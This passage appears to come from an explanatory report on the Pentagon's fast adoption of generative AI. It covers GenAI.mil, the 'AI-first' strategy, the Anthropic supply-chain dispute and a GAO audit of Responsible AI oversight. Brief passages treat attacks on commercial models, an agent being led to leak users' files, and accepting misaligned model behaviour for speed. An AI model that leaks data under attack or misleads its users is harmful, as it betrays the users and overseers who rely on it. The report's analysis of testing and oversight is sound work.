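Khlaaf argued in 2025 that commercial models pose a much greater security threat than purpose-built military ones. The AI Now Institute republished these comments, which were about the July contracts. One plausible reason is that anyone can practise attacks on the public version of a commercial model. A purpose-built model would be harder for outsiders to study, but fewer people would look for its flaws, and it might be less capable. Khlaaf also took the department's enthusiastic announcement as a sign that it had not properly assessed the models. The announcement is weak evidence for that, and the department put ChatGPT through months of security testing before adding it to GenAI.mil (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

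Testing can find known attacks, but attackers keep inventing new ones, so it is safer to also limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds. An agent that can read a user's files but can't send email or open web addresses has far fewer ways to leak them to an outsider. Requiring the user's approval before each message also offers some protection, as long as the user reads the message first.

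## 2026: speed becomes policy, and critics and auditors respond

Hegseth made rapid adoption of AI the department's official policy a month after GenAI.mil launched. On 9 January 2026 the department issued three coordinated memoranda on AI, data and innovation, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. The most important for responsible use is Hegseth's memorandum to senior leaders, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), in which he directs the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force.

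The strategy applies to the whole department and does not name the cell, but the cell's main product, GenAI.mil, is one of seven "Pace-Setting Projects" that Hegseth wants other units to follow. Another, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it, so the strategy goes well beyond office work.

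The cell's place in the hierarchy had already changed in August 2025. The GAO noted that the department then moved the CDAO, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Emil Michael holds that post, and his organisation includes the cell.

### Orders for faster adoption

Hegseth's central claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend, and in that sense he was accepting some misbehaviour in exchange for speed. In a bureaucracy it can also mean agreement among offices. Hegseth made the same point in a January speech at SpaceX that also criticised slow "staffing and committee cycles", according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always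 followed, report shows* (2026). The second meaning is less alarming, but his orders put pressure on testing as well as on committees:

- The CDAO must arrange deliveries with vendors so that the department can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. This becomes a primary criterion for buying models.
- Michael must set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that do not come from statute.
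- The CDAO may direct the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. An office that refuses a CDAO data request has seven days to justify the refusal to Michael.
- The CDAO must measure how fast the seven projects deploy AI, and how much people use AI systems and what effect the systems have on missions. Future funding will depend mainly on the usage and mission measures.

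The barriers Hegseth wants to eliminate include those in authorities to operate and in "test and evaluation and certification". The board can waive department policy, which includes the 2020 principles, the 2022 plan and the GenAI Toolkit, but it cannot waive an act of Congress. The toolkit was already voluntary, so the board matters more for reviews that could stop a project.

Some waivers would be sensible, such as one that avoids repeating a security review already completed for another network. But Michael oversees both the office that must deliver AI quickly and the board that can remove requirements in its way. Hegseth did not ask for a published list of waivers with reasons, which would help Congress spot the bad ones.

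The measures may change behaviour more than the board does. Hegseth does not list an error rate among them. Mission impact could reflect errors if the CDAO counts harm from wrong answers as well as time saved, but usage can't, because it includes use of a chatbot that misleads people. Hegseth also ordered a budget review of exercises that do not meaningfully include AI, which gives commanders a reason to use a tool before they trust it.

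### Responsible AI redefined

One part of the strategy "clarifies" Responsible AI under the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It sets two requirements for models:

- The department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses". The CDAO had 90 days, until 9 April, to establish benchmarks for objectivity.
- Models must be free of usage policies (a vendor's rules on what its model may be used for) that could limit lawful military applications. The department's acquisition chief had 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

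A model with no political slant can still output a procurement rule that does not exist, so the benchmarks, which are right to demand truthfulness, will do more for reliability if they also measure ordinary factual errors. The ban on ideological tuning could also discourage work on the "equitable" principle of 2020, because developers often use tuning to reduce unintended bias. Truthfulness and equity need not conflict. If a medical summariser tends to omit women's symptoms, correcting it makes it both fairer and more accurate.

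Hegseth did not repeal the 2020 principles, and the GAO still defines Responsible AI as the department's way of implementing them. But he ordered the CDAO to align all existing AI policy guidance with the strategy. The order presumably covers the GenAI Toolkit, but it is unclear whether the CDAO has revised it. CDAO officials told the GAO that their policy branch planned to write or adjust AI policy and was comparing AI uses with existing policy to find gaps and safety problems.

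### The argument for speed

The department's case for speed starts from military competition. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," Michael said, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. If an adversary gets better planning and intelligence tools first, American troops may die as a result, though nobody would record those deaths as an AI failure. The GAO, which does not advocate haste, also accepts that adversaries are investing heavily in AI.

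Delay can also make the department's own tools less safe, because staff will keep using the old model in the meantime, and it may be worse. If the current model gives false answers 4% of the time and its successor 2%, then at 50,000 questions a day, a 30-day delay would produce 30,000 additional false answers. This is a good argument for updating quickly, but it assumes that the new model is better at the task staff use it for. A model can improve on average and still get worse at one task, and only a test of that task would show the decline.

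Hegseth also wants to learn from use in the field, with feedback "within days not years" and projects in which "failure accelerates learning". The argument for learning this way, like Task Force Lima's case for early pilots, is weaker where a mistake could do serious harm. NPR noted that AI researchers and international organisations have long called for strict regulation of AI weapons that could behave unpredictably or operate with little human control, because such weapons could endanger soldiers and civilians and cause rapid escalation.

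The strategy nevertheless makes the same case for speed in the kill chain as in office chatbots. Hegseth told officials to approach risk "as if we were at war". A wartime commander may well accept more risk but still needs to know how large it is, and the department learns that through testing.

### What testers can do in 30 days

Hegseth's order requires an arrangement that makes it possible to deploy new models within 30 days. It does not require officials to deploy every new model, so they could still hold back one that failed its tests. How much they can learn from testing in that time depends mostly on preparation.

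A team can reuse its test questions for each update and automate many known attacks. At ten minutes per answer, one person could check 200 answers in about 33 hours, less than a working week. A month is therefore plenty of time to learn whether an update has broken something that used to work.

Rare but serious errors take much more effort to test for. To be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, testers would need to check about 30,000 randomly chosen answers and find none. At two minutes each, that is 1,000 hours of checking, or about six people working full time for the month. The department would need nearly 300 people to test 50 different uses. Software could do part of the checking, but it would also make mistakes. If three vendors each released four models a year, a new 30-day period would begin every month on average, so the work would be almost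 continuous.

Some effects take more than a month to appear, no matter how many testers there are. For example, users may gradually check a model's output less carefully as the model improves. Adding a new vendor also seems to take longer than updating an existing vendor's model, since ChatGPT and Grok reached GenAI.mil nearly eight months after the strategy.

The department could gain time by asking vendors for access to each model before public release. It could also keep the 30-day target for office work and set a slower schedule for decision support, a distinction the strategy does not make.

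### The Anthropic dispute: who sets limits on use

Hegseth's demand for models without vendor restrictions soon led to a conflict between Anthropic and the department as a whole. The main known effect on the cell was that Claude stayed off GenAI.mil.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused.

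The two sides disagreed less about the uses themselves than about who should decide on them. Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered its removal within 180 days.

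Michael gave most of the department's reasons. He wrote that Anthropic could alter the model's guardrails and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. He doubted the company would keep the software running. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

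Outside groups also took sides. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a vendor's control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. In their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked to file a brief supporting Anthropic's request for temporary relief.

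The courts have reached different results under two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin struck down a designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under the narrower law. She called the government's record "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She also found "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).

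On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a broader procurement security law of 2018. The majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. In its view, Anthropic's lack of a kill switch did not settle the matter, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. It also rejected the claim that the department had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, finding that the department had acted because the company refused a contract term.

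Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). A rehearing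 might come too late to affect the department's choice of software. The department's chief technology officer said in September that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI workload off Anthropic's models (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

The department is right that a company should not be able to stop a lawful operation midway, and voters can't remove a company's executives. But "any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does, and some of the Pentagon's limits on autonomous weapons are its own policy, which its leaders can change. Vendors may know where their models fail, so a contract could let the government choose among lawful uses while requiring the vendor to list those for which it considers the model unreliable.

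A separate presidential memorandum, issued in June, deals more directly with the fear of a sudden shutdown. Constantin wrote that it required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. The requirement also gives the department a chance to test each update, although the 30-day target will add pressure to approve it.

### Congress and model oversight

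Congress can set limits that neither a vendor nor the Barrier Removal Board could waive, mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law. According to INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, the House and Senate committee versions for fiscal 2026 directed the department to adopt commercial AI, develop governance frameworks and set up teams from several offices to manage, oversee and assess models.

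These provisions would legally require oversight of models but leave much of the detail to the department. A small team could formally comply while testing very little. Congress could ask for more specific evidence, such as error rates for each high-risk use or a list of the models that officials rejected.

On 14 October 2026 the GAO, Congress's auditor, published a review of how the department was carrying out its Responsible AI guidance. A Senate report on the previous year's defence bill had called for the review.

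### The GAO's audit

The GAO surveyed ten Pentagon components, not including the cell, about one AI use each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The uses included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. The GAO warned that such a small selection could not represent the whole department.

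The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). It therefore predates both GenAI.mil and Hegseth's strategy, although the GAO updated its case summaries through March 2026. The survey is better evidence of the department's safeguards before it accelerated than of the effects of acceleration.

Every component had taken at least one governance step, and nine had set up an oversight body or begun to. But four respondents said none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets, the six priority areas from 2021. Three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and the other seven said someone would.

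Six respondents said their offices had identified operational risks and four said they had not. The four are probably the greater concern, since almost any military system has risks and a team that has found none may not have looked hard enough. But some of the ten projects were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also told NPR that the tenets came from a memo, not a department instruction. Hegseth's strategy is also a memo, but he attached deadlines, monthly reports and funding decisions to it.

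In their written responses, the Marine Corps said Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, and the Air Force said industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Hegseth wants GenAI.mil to offer models at all classification levels, so the tools for assessing them need to be available at those levels too.

A 2023 memo had authorised ten Responsible AI positions at the CDAO, including an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026. Officials thought the office was unlikely to fill the rest while it restructured. The department knew of 378 AI uses at the time, or 126 for each filled position, and thought the true number was higher, though its components do much of the Responsible AI work themselves. In April 2026, 29 of the 2022 plan's 64 lines of effort were still incomplete.

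The Responsible AI Working Council, where components have discussed shared problems since 2021, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, a gap that covered most of the cell's first eight months. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit of guidance on generative AI. Officials from four components told the GAO that they had problems during the gap that collaboration could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble getting information about other components' practices while it built its own governance structure. The council has resumed its meetings but still has no charter, and the GAO thought it could stop meeting again.

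The GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council and address the shortage of Responsible AI staff. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and workforce, which were still open in May 2026. The department agreed to both new recommendations by email. It had not carried them out by 22 October, and did not answer when NPR asked for a date. Eight days was too short to expect new staff, but the CDAO itself has doubts about filling the vacancies, so the staffing promise is hard to rely on. The charter should be easier to complete because it needs no new hires.
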